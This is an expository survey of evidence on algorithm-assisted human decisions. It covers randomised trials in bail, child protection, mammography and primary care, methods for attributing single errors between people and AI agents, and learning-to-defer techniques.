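*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to set cash bail. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

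The PSA rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of new violent crime. It uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. For missed court dates, a pending charge adds 1 point, a past conviction adds 1, and a single missed date in the last two years adds 2, so a person with all three gets a score of 4 (Imai, 2025, *Does AI help humans make better decisions*). A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

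The trial randomised which cases came with the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data from a one-year follow-up of 1,891 people.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail set, judge without PSA | Cash bail set, judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| all cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

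The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0). If the PSA never pushed the judge away from its recommendation, the reliance level was about 19%, meaning that the PSA changed the decision in that share of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed. But nobody can tell which cases these were. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge set it in about 28 more cases than the unassisted rate would predict, and those cases look just like the other 145 in which the judge set it.

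### Comparing errors when some outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, distinguish two kinds of error. The first, which is visible in court records, is releasing someone on a signature bond who then misses a court date or commits a new crime. The second is requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The records can be used to estimate how much the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changed the frequency of this second error, though not the frequency itself.

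The reasoning is the same as in the comparison of a strict and a lenient judge, except that the two groups are alike because of random assignment rather than by assumption. Both should contain the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. So if the share who get a signature bond and cause no trouble is one percentage point higher in one group, the share who get unnecessary cash bail must be one point lower in that group.

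Without the PSA, 211 of 943 people got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 494 got a signature bond and did not commit one. With the PSA, the numbers were 202 and 503 of 948. Signature bonds followed by a crime therefore fell by 1.1 percentage points, and unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7. The table gives the same calculation for all three outcomes, using the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

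| Outcome | Bonds followed by this outcome (points) | Unnecessary cash bail (points) | All errors (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 (3.8) |
| new crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 (3.7) |
| new violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 (2.6) |

None of these changes is distinguishable from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the characteristics of the people arrested, reach the same conclusion. The PSA could still have had an effect, because the 95% interval for new crime runs from about 9 fewer errors per 100 cases to 5.5 more.

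The calculation assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the judge's choice between signature bond and cash bail. This would be false if the judge told people their scores and hearing them changed what they did. It could also be false because the judge can order monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis ignores. If the PSA led to more monitoring, and monitoring prevented crimes, the judge would seem to have become better at choosing whom to release. The analysis also assumes that seeing the PSA in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides the others. If the judge learned from the PSA which facts matter, decisions would improve both in cases with the PSA and in cases without it, and the comparison would miss that improvement.

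### What if the score had decided alone?

The PSA never decided a case by itself, but the researchers know what it recommended in each one. The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the PSA. In 659 of them, the judge's decision matched the recommendation, so both would have made the same errors. In another 195, the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, and the outcomes are known. The outcome under a signature bond is unknown only in the other 89 cases, where the judge set cash bail against the recommendation.

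For violent crime, this is enough to show that the PSA would have made more errors than the judge. Only 36 people with a signature bond committed a new violent crime, so the PSA was right in at most 36 of the 195 cases and wrong in at least 159. That is at least 123 more errors than the judge made in these cases. Even if the PSA was right in all 89 of the remaining cases, it would still have made 34 more errors overall, or 3.6 percentage points.

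Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such bounds further by using both groups and the features of each case. They find that following the PSA alone would lead to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions for all three outcomes, and that its total error rate is significantly higher than the judge's for violent crime. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It was also harsher than the judge, but it did not have the police account or what the lawyers said in court.

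However, the result depends heavily on how the errors are weighted. Violent crime is rare, so if both kinds of error count equally, any system that sets more cash bail will tend to do worse. The PSA recommends cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge sets it in 25%. By the same measure, never setting cash bail would beat the judge unless at least half of the 238 people given cash bail would have committed a violent crime if released on a signature bond. Thirteen of them committed a violent crime despite the bail. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly preferable to the PSA only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, it is unclear from the data which is better.

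The finding is compatible with the earlier study in which a risk tool outperformed 90% of judges at the same release rate, because the PSA may rank people well by risk but recommend cash bail too often.

### Child protection: better outcomes without following the score

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in which workers decided, with or without a risk tool, whether to investigate possible child maltreatment. Access to the tool reduced maltreatment-related hospital admissions, and admissions for child injuries fell by 29%. The reductions were larger for disadvantaged groups.

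Workers with the tool investigated fewer of the families it rated high-risk, and more of those it rated low-risk, than workers without it. Among children with the same predicted risk, they also focused more on those in greatest danger. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool led workers to look more closely at information that complements the score. An analyst who counted agreement with the score would have concluded that the workers were misusing the tool.

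Hospital admissions can reveal harm to a child whether or not anyone investigated the family, so comparing them between the two groups avoids much of the selective-labels problem. But an admission doesn't prove that the worker made a mistake, since an investigation might not have prevented the injury.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another trial, in which workers' decisions did change with the risk score. The trial covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though this may be partly because children in foster care no longer live in the home that people would report.

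### Breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the main results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

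HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a 12% reduction. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer to almost a fifth more. The trial supports the claim that AI screening is not meaningfully worse, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

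The evidence that AI screening detects more cancers is stronger. The medical reference service epocrates reports that standard screening found 73.8% of the cancers and AI screening found significantly more (p = 0.031), while 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly given the all-clear in both groups. Earlier results showed that AI screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

But the trial changed several things at once. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. If a cancer was missed, the AI may have failed to mark it, or the radiologist may have dismissed a correct mark. A second radiologist might have caught it, or it may not have been visible yet. The difference between the two groups measures the combined effect of these changes. To separate their effects,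 a trial would need additional groups, such as one in which two radiologists always read each mammogram with the AI's marks. To attribute a particular missed cancer to the radiologist or the AI, researchers would need to check the images and the record of what the AI marked.

### Language models in clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an assistant built on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma. The assistant read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the assistant and 51 to work without it.

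The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the assistant and 2.0% of 4,654 without. After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Neither comparison shows a clear effect. Adjustment could reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585.

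Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these responses unjustified, which suggests considerable under-reliance. But the sample contains only cases with an alert, so it doesn't show how often the assistant overlooked a mistake.

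Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had studied an almost identical tool in the same network of clinics. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes the model. In about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. Fewer errors may not visibly reduce treatment failure, because many patients recover even after a wrong decision.

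These comparisons don't show what an assisted clinician would have done alone. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) recorded this at two Nigerian clinics by having health workers write a care plan for every patient before they saw a language model's feedback, then letting them revise it. Doctors who examined and treated the same patients judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check. The patients' later health can't be used to tell which plan was better, because the doctors took over their treatment.

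### How many cases a trial needs

A trial large enough to measure an average effect is usually too small to show which users or cases benefit. Suppose an analyst compares the effect of advice on two equally common types of case. Each type has half the data, so the standard error of its effect is about 1.4 times that of the average effect. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the standard error by about 1.4 again. The difference therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect, and measuring it equally well takes four times as many cases. Estimating how much that difference varies between two types of user takes sixteen times as many cases as measuring the average effect.

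With the variation seen in Dane County, a trial would need about 8,200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the error rate. It would need about 33,000 to detect a 5-point difference in that change between two types of case, and about 130,000 to detect whether that difference varies by 5 points between two types of user. An error model is meant to estimate these last two effects, which are interactions.

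Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. In the raw counts, the share who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84% among women and fell from 74% to 72% among men. The difference between these changes is 6.6 points with a standard error of 4.5, so it could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues report results for four subgroups, three outcomes and three measures of error. If the PSA had no effect, we would still expect about two of those 36 results to look significant.

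Trials of rare outcomes need still more patients. The Kenyan trial needed 9,000 because it was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000. For questions about users, the main limit is the number of users. A test of whether experienced officers benefit more than new ones has to rely on the 52 officers who had the assistant and the 51 who didn't, and more patients per officer would do little to make up for having so few officers.

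## Case reports and logs: tracing a single error

After a serious mistake, a hospital wants to know what went wrong with that one patient. A trial measures only average effects, so investigators reconstruct the case from logs, messages and interviews. They then ask whether the outcome would have been right if the person or the AI had acted differently.

### The counterfactual test

A structural causal model makes this question precise. It consists of equations that describe how each event depends on earlier ones, plus background variables for everything the equations leave out, such as how alert a radiologist was that day. To test one case, the analyst infers likely values for the background variables from what happened, changes one action, and recalculates the outcome.

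The radiologist in the earlier example withdrew a correctly marked finding because the AI gave it a low likelihood. The decision would have been right if either the AI had given a high likelihood or the radiologist had kept the mark. By contrast, suppose a clinic treats patients only if both the doctor and the AI flag the disease, and both miss it. If only one miss were corrected, the patient would still go untreated, because the rule requires both flags.

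A Shapley share is a contributor's average effect over all the orders in which an analyst could correct the mistakes. (The same averaging divides an error model's prediction among its features.) Two mistakes allow two orders:

| | Radiologist's case: either correction is enough | Clinic's case: both corrections are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the AI first | AI 1, person 0 | AI 0, person 1 |
| Correct the person first | AI 0, person 1 | AI 1, person 0 |
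| Average | half each | half each |

The remedies differ even though the shares are identical. The radiologist's hospital needs to prevent only one of the two mistakes and can choose the easier one. The clinic has to prevent both, or change its rule so that one flag is enough.

A measure by Chockler and Halpern distinguishes the two cases. It gives each contributor a score of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other changes needed before that contributor's action makes a difference. The radiologist and the AI each score 1, while the doctor and the AI in the clinic each score 1/2. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, cites experiments in which this measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test did.

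### What counts as normal conduct

To correct a mistake, the analyst replaces what someone did with what they should have done, which requires a standard of normal conduct. The equal split in the radiologist's case assumes that a normal radiologist would have kept the mark. Suppose instead that only 40% of competent radiologists would have kept it after seeing the AI's output. Correcting the radiologist first then prevents the error with a probability of 0.4, so the radiologist's effect is 0.4 and the AI's is 0.6. If the analyst corrects the AI first, its effect is 1 and the radiologist's is 0. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of 20% for the radiologist and 80% for the AI.

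The same events can be blamed entirely on the AI or entirely on the radiologist, depending on what counts as normal. If the hospital had told its staff to follow the AI in doubtful cases, withdrawing the mark was normal and the AI's share of the error is 100%. If the manufacturer had announced that the AI misses one such finding in ten, someone could call the miss normal and assign the whole error to the radiologist.

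Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, make the standard explicit. They measure the blameworthiness of an action against a chosen reference action:

blameworthiness = max(0, P(error | action) − P(error | reference action))

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin then discount the result if the action saves time or money. Suppose a hospital lets an AI decide the easy cases, and 15% of the hospital's diagnoses are wrong. Before the discount, the blameworthiness of this policy is 0.05 compared with doctors who decide every case and err on 10%, and zero compared with an AI that decides every case and errs on 20%. They prefer this approach to Shapley shares, which can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task.

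To assign responsibility for a single error, they consider an AI that decides when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a person. They call an error "inevitable" if a person deciding alone would also have made it, and "avoidable" if not. They hold the person responsible for inevitable errors on flagged cases, and the AI and the designers of the flagging rule responsible for all other errors.

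The main demonstration uses 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. No doctor took part. A weak neural network served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. The system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The method assigns responsibility for the 156 avoidable or unflagged errors to the AI and its designers, although asking the "doctor" would have prevented only 73. It assigns them the other 83 because of a norm that the AI should request help, even though the help would have failed.

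The method would be harder to apply to real doctors, because nobody would know what they would have said about cases they never saw. A doctor could also change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's output on a flagged case. The method would count that error as avoidable and assign it to the AI and its designers, even though the AI had flagged the case for review and the doctor had made the decision. The demonstration leaves out this kind of over-reliance because it replaces the doctor with an image classifier, which can't be misled by advice.

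In another demonstration, GPT-4 replaced one of two people who graded school essays. The combined grades agreed with the reference grades at 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers report the remaining 0.522 as blameworthiness. But that figure compares the pair with perfect grading instead of two human graders, so it includes errors the human grader would have made anyway.

### When one decision changes the next

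Changing one decision in a patient's treatment can change what everyone does afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI treating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. The paper estimates that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure.

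To explain this figure, they keep the ventilation at step 10 but replace all later actions with those that the clinician and the AI would have taken after the override. This raises the chance of success to 37.4%. The other 44.6 points come from the override's effect on the patient's condition. They then use Shapley shares to divide the 37.4 points between the clinician and the AI. A reviewer who saw only the 82% might attribute the whole effect to one bad choice, although nearly half of it depends on the later actions of both.

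Such figures also depend on an assumption that data can't confirm. Suppose half of all patients would recover if given ventilation, and half would recover if given vasopressors. If the same patients recover on either treatment, a patient who didn't recover on ventilation wouldn't have recovered on vasopressors. If each treatment works for exactly the patients whom the other fails, vasopressors would have worked for that patient. A randomised trial would give the same results in both situations. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume "noise monotonicity", which means roughly that hidden factors favouring a patient under one treatment don't count against that patient under another.

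In the same group's earlier work, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several ways of dividing blame for average performance. It concludes that none is best, because the properties people might want from a method conflict. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) moves to blame for specific events in a single run.

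### Who introduced and who caught each error

Simulations come with a complete causal model, but a real team leaves only a record of its messages and actions. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a record, kept at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, a US facility that produces intense X-rays. One scientist worked with a team of AI agents for more than 50 hours over three sessions. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and wrote reports.

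Afterwards, a language model searched the transcripts and found 392 corrections. For each one, it traced who had introduced the error, who first caught it and who fixed it. The table sums the published counts for the three sessions.

| Error introduced by | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by a specialist agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the scientist | 2 | 14 | 5 | 21 |
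| the lead agent | 27 | 88 | 75 | 190 |
| a specialist agent | 26 | 66 | 53 | 145 |
| unknown | 2 | 8 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 57 | 176 | 159 | 392 |

The scientist and the agents tended to catch different mistakes. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, such as a wrong data folder that the scientist had given them, while the scientist often noticed results that looked wrong in a plot. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting but did not check whether it worked. The scientist then saw that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent found and fixed the fault in the program.

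The counts don't show who was more reliable. The scientist introduced 21 errors in 820 messages, or 2.6 per 100, while the lead agent introduced 5.7 per 100. But the scientist's messages were short, and the agents produced over 99% of the text. For the same amount of text, the scientist introduced roughly 30 times as many errors as the lead agent. Neither rate accounts for how many opportunities each had to make a mistake.

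The attributions also contain mistakes. Two models from another company checked each correction in full, including who got credit for each step, and confirmed 84% and 79% of them. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21. Any single attribution may therefore be wrong, and Luthra and colleagues base their conclusions on overall shares. For example, 59–68% of corrections involved more than one participant in introducing, catching or fixing the error, and this range hardly changed when they counted only corrections confirmed by both outside models.

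The study covers one scientist, one facility and one agent platform, and only errors that somebody caught. Unnoticed mistakes left no correction in the transcript, so the table can't show what share of all errors the team caught.

### Automating the search for the decisive step

Reading logs by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the mistake responsible for each of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. This took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The resulting benchmark, Who&When, tests whether a language model picks the same agent and step as the experts.

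It defines a "decisive error" as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and attributes the failure to the earliest one. Papers differ on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the first mistake would nearly always make the run succeed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the agents continue without further adjustment. Under this version, if a run contains two independent mistakes and both need correcting, as in the clinic's case, no single step is decisive.

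In the original tests with GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, slightly better than the 11.6% expected from random guessing.

Liao and colleagues improved on this by tracing information backwards from the wrong final answer. A language model marks where a mistake entered, spread or disappeared, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then picks at most four candidate steps and judges, without rerunning the agents, whether repairing each would have led to a correct answer.

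Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models also do better without such a procedure. In the table, short logs average about 9 steps and long ones 29.

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
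| GPT-4o, tracing errors (Liao and colleagues) | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt (same study) | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt (same study) | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Most differences between the lower four rows are too small to rank the methods. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so the 39% would be 11 of 28 logs, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 58%. Even so, current systems miss the step the experts chose in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

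*Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports many long logs in which the predicted step was more than 30 steps away from the right one.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models' internal activations contain more information about errors than their answers do. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models. For one model, the classifier found the failing step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But the classifier, unlike the prompted model, had been trained on logs in which experts had marked the failing step, so it may partly have learned where in a log experts tend to place the blame. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) deliberately uses a step's position as a clue and reports better results than methods based on language models, in much less time.

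These tools are more useful for finding patterns than for explaining individual failures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in the long logs, despite their poor accuracy on single runs. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve first. However, the contributors in the benchmark are all AI agents, and a log may not show why a person accepted bad advice.

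### What an accident report adds

In March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

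The car's data show that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. A video shows the operator looking down for most of the last few seconds. From these recordings alone, the crash looks like one mistake by the software and one by the operator.

The investigators also examined how Uber had designed the job and the car. The company had replaced crews of two with a single operator, who had to watch the road through long, mostly uneventful drives. It had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had programmed that system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The Board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak supervision of operators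 and its failure to address automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

These facts would change a Shapley calculation. Suppose that an attentive operator, better software, working emergency brakes or a second crew member would each have prevented the death. If an analyst considers only the operator and the software, each gets half of the responsibility. Adding the brakes and the second crew member reduces each share to a quarter, even though the operator's conduct is the same.

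### Hindsight and the missing successes

Investigators know how the case ended, which makes the outcome seem easier to foresee than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them an outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that a patient had cancer may find a faint shadow obvious and judge the radiologist too harshly. One precaution is to mix in successful cases and have reviewers judge each decision without knowing the outcome.

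Who&When has no such cases, because Zhang and colleagues kept only failed runs. The experts knew that every run had failed, and their labels may share this bias. The benchmark also can't show how often a method would find a "decisive error" in a run that went well.

Investigators can't tell whether a suspicious feature is related to errors unless they also look at correct decisions. Suppose a hospital reviews 50 errors and finds that in 40 of them (80%) the doctor accepted the AI's advice within five seconds. If doctors also accept the advice that quickly in 80% of their correct decisions, quick acceptance isn't associated with errors. If they do so in only 20% of correct decisions, the odds of an error are 16 times as high after a quick acceptance. To find out, the hospital could compare each error with a few correct decisions on similar cases by similar doctors. A strong association would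 justify an experiment to test whether haste caused the errors.

Organisations often have the records for such a comparison but don't look at them. Uber's managers could have reviewed recordings of operators on ordinary trips, but the Safety Board found that they rarely did. A sample of those recordings would have shown how often operators looked away when nothing happened.

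## Tests of allocation: who should decide which case

An organisation that can predict errors can use the predictions to choose who decides each case. It has to estimate in advance how likely the person and the AI are each to be right alone, then give the case to whichever is more likely to be right. A model of the errors they make together isn't enough, because it mixes the person's own mistakes with the effects of the AI's advice.

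Suppose the AI marks 300 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example as uncertain. Working alone, the person would get 240 of these right and the AI would get 200. On the other 700, the person would get 560 right and the AI would get 650. If the person decides the uncertain cases and the AI decides the rest, 890 decisions are right. This equals the rational benchmark and is more than the 865 that the person got right with the AI's advice, even though the person reads only 300 cases.

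### Learning to defer

A rule that sends some cases to the person and others to the AI is called deferral. Learning to defer means training the AI and this rule together. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with framing the problem in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the objective as the average error of the whole system:

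L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here x is the case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the AI's answer and m is the person's answer. The rule r(x) is 1 if the person decides and 0 if the AI does, and 1(·) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system's score counts the person's errors on deferred cases, so the system can't improve its score by deferring hard cases that the person would also get wrong.

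The objective can also include a penalty for the person's time. In the example, deferral prevents 40 of the errors that the AI would make alone, but the person has to read 300 cases. Deferral is therefore worthwhile only if the penalty for reading a case is less than about 13% of the penalty for an error.

A simpler approach is to train the AI alone and defer to the person whenever the AI's confidence is below some threshold, but this doesn't account for the person's accuracy. If the AI is right on 60% of blurred images and the person on 50%, deferring those images adds errors. A better version trains a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and defers when the person is more likely to be right than the AI. With unlimited data and a flexible enough AI, this gives the best possible rule.

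Real AI systems have limited data and capacity, and an AI trained alone may spend them on cases the person could handle. Suppose 60% of cases are routine and the person always gets them right, while the other 40% are unusual and the person is right on half. A very simple AI can use only one of two formulas:

| | Right on routine cases | Right on unusual cases | AI alone | Person decides routine cases, AI unusual ones |
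|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 80% | 60% | 72% | 84% |
| Formula B | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |

Training the AI alone would select formula A, and no deferral rule added afterwards could recover the 14 points lost by not choosing B.

### The training method of 2020

The objective counts whole errors, so it jumps between 0 and 1 and standard training methods can't minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives a probability q to each answer and to deferring, and these add up to 1. For each training example, the loss is

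loss = −log q(y) − 1(m = y) · log q(defer)

If the person got the example wrong, the second term disappears and the network learns only to predict the right answer. If the person got it right, the network can also reduce the loss by making deferral more probable.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" with a probability of 70%, and the person is right on 80% of such cases. The loss is lowest when the network gives "yes" 0.7/1.8 = 0.39, "no" 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 and "defer" 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. Deferral has the highest value exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer. Training methods with this property are called consistent, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes this loss as the first consistent one for learning to defer.

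The consistency guarantee assumes unlimited data and a fully flexible network. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes a later finding, from 2023, that training with this loss may not find an error-free combination of a simple AI and a simple deferral rule, even when one exists.

Mozannar and Sontag found a similar limit in their own tests. They generated 200 artificial datasets, each with two groups of cases, and simulated an expert who handled one group as well as possible. Joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing confidences (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1) when an extra setting made the AI ignore the examples the expert got right. It did no better without that setting.

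Another test used small photographs in ten categories. About 50 crowd workers had labelled each photograph, and the researchers simulated an average worker by drawing one of its labels at random.

| | Accuracy | Share of images the person labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 95.2% | 100% |
| Comparing confidences | 95.1% | 21% |
| Joint training | 96.3% | 48% |

Joint training was more accurate, but it used more than twice as much human work. The person had to label about 23 more images for each additional error it prevented. For a low-stakes task, comparing confidences might be the better choice.

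### Several experts and new users

Newer methods choose among several people. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) combined the same crowd labels into three "experts" and added noise so that each was reliable only on certain categories. Its method sent images to more accurate experts than a baseline that deferred to a random expert whenever the AI's confidence was below 50%. The labels came from real people, but the differences in expertise were artificial and may be much clearer than those between colleagues in a hospital department.

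The system can also choose what the person sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to select both the expert and the information that expert receives. It shows that simply combining a loss for choosing the expert with a loss for choosing the information can lead to the wrong rule.

A deferral rule trained on current staff may not suit a new colleague. The method by Pitawela and colleagues groups people by their typical mistakes. A newcomer labels a small test set, such as 20 images from each of ten categories, and the method assigns them to the most similar group. A network trained for that group then combines the newcomer's answer with the image to give the final answer, rather than deferring.

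On pictures of clothing, 182 new users were 66% accurate alone and 88% accurate with the method. A version without groups reached 85% and failed to help 14 of the users. Grouping made a larger difference on another set of images, where it raised accuracy from 92% to 99%.

The researchers simulated these users' test answers from estimates of how often each real annotator confused one category with another. A simulated user is therefore as likely to mislabel a clear picture of a shirt as an unclear one. Real people err more on unclear pictures, where the AI is probably weaker too, so the results are likely to be too optimistic. The method also excludes users who are more accurate than the AI, 549 of 2,571 people on one dataset. Those who remain would improve to some extent just by adopting the AI's answers.

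### Advice only when it should help

When a person has to make every decision, an error model can still determine when the AI gives advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) does this with TeamRules, an algorithm that learns short if-then rules, such as a loan recommendation based on up to three facts about the applicant. TeamRules gives no advice on cases the rules don't cover.

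TeamRules needs the person's past decisions and a model of when that person accepts advice that contradicts them. Earlier research had found that people's confidence in their own answer helps to predict this. In simplified form, the algorithm minimises the sum over all cases of

P(accept) · 1(the resulting answer is wrong) + α · 1(the advice contradicts the person)

The first term gives the most weight to cases where the person would listen. The second is a penalty for the time and effort of dealing with a contradiction, where α is the size of that penalty as a fraction of the penalty for an error.

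Suppose that on one kind of loan application, the AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with a loan officer, who accepts 60% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. Showing the advice then prevents 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36 errors per disagreement. If α is 0.1, subtracting it leaves a net gain of 0.26. If the officer accepted only 10% of the advice, showing it would prevent 0.06 errors, which is less than α, so it would be better not to show it.

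TeamRules also withholds any advice whose chance of acceptance is below 50%. This cutoff can exclude useful advice. With a 40% chance of acceptance, the advice in this example would still have a net gain of 0.14.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on three real and two artificial datasets, using only simulated users. On one artificial dataset, with α set to zero, users who accepted advice mostly where they were weak erred on 9.3% of cases alone, 8.4% with TeamRules, and 17.7% with a method that always gave advice. The researchers had designed this dataset so that no permitted set of rules could be right on more than half of all cases, which exaggerates the harm of always giving advice. When users knew exactly when to accept advice and contradictions carried no penalty, always giving advice was often the best policy.

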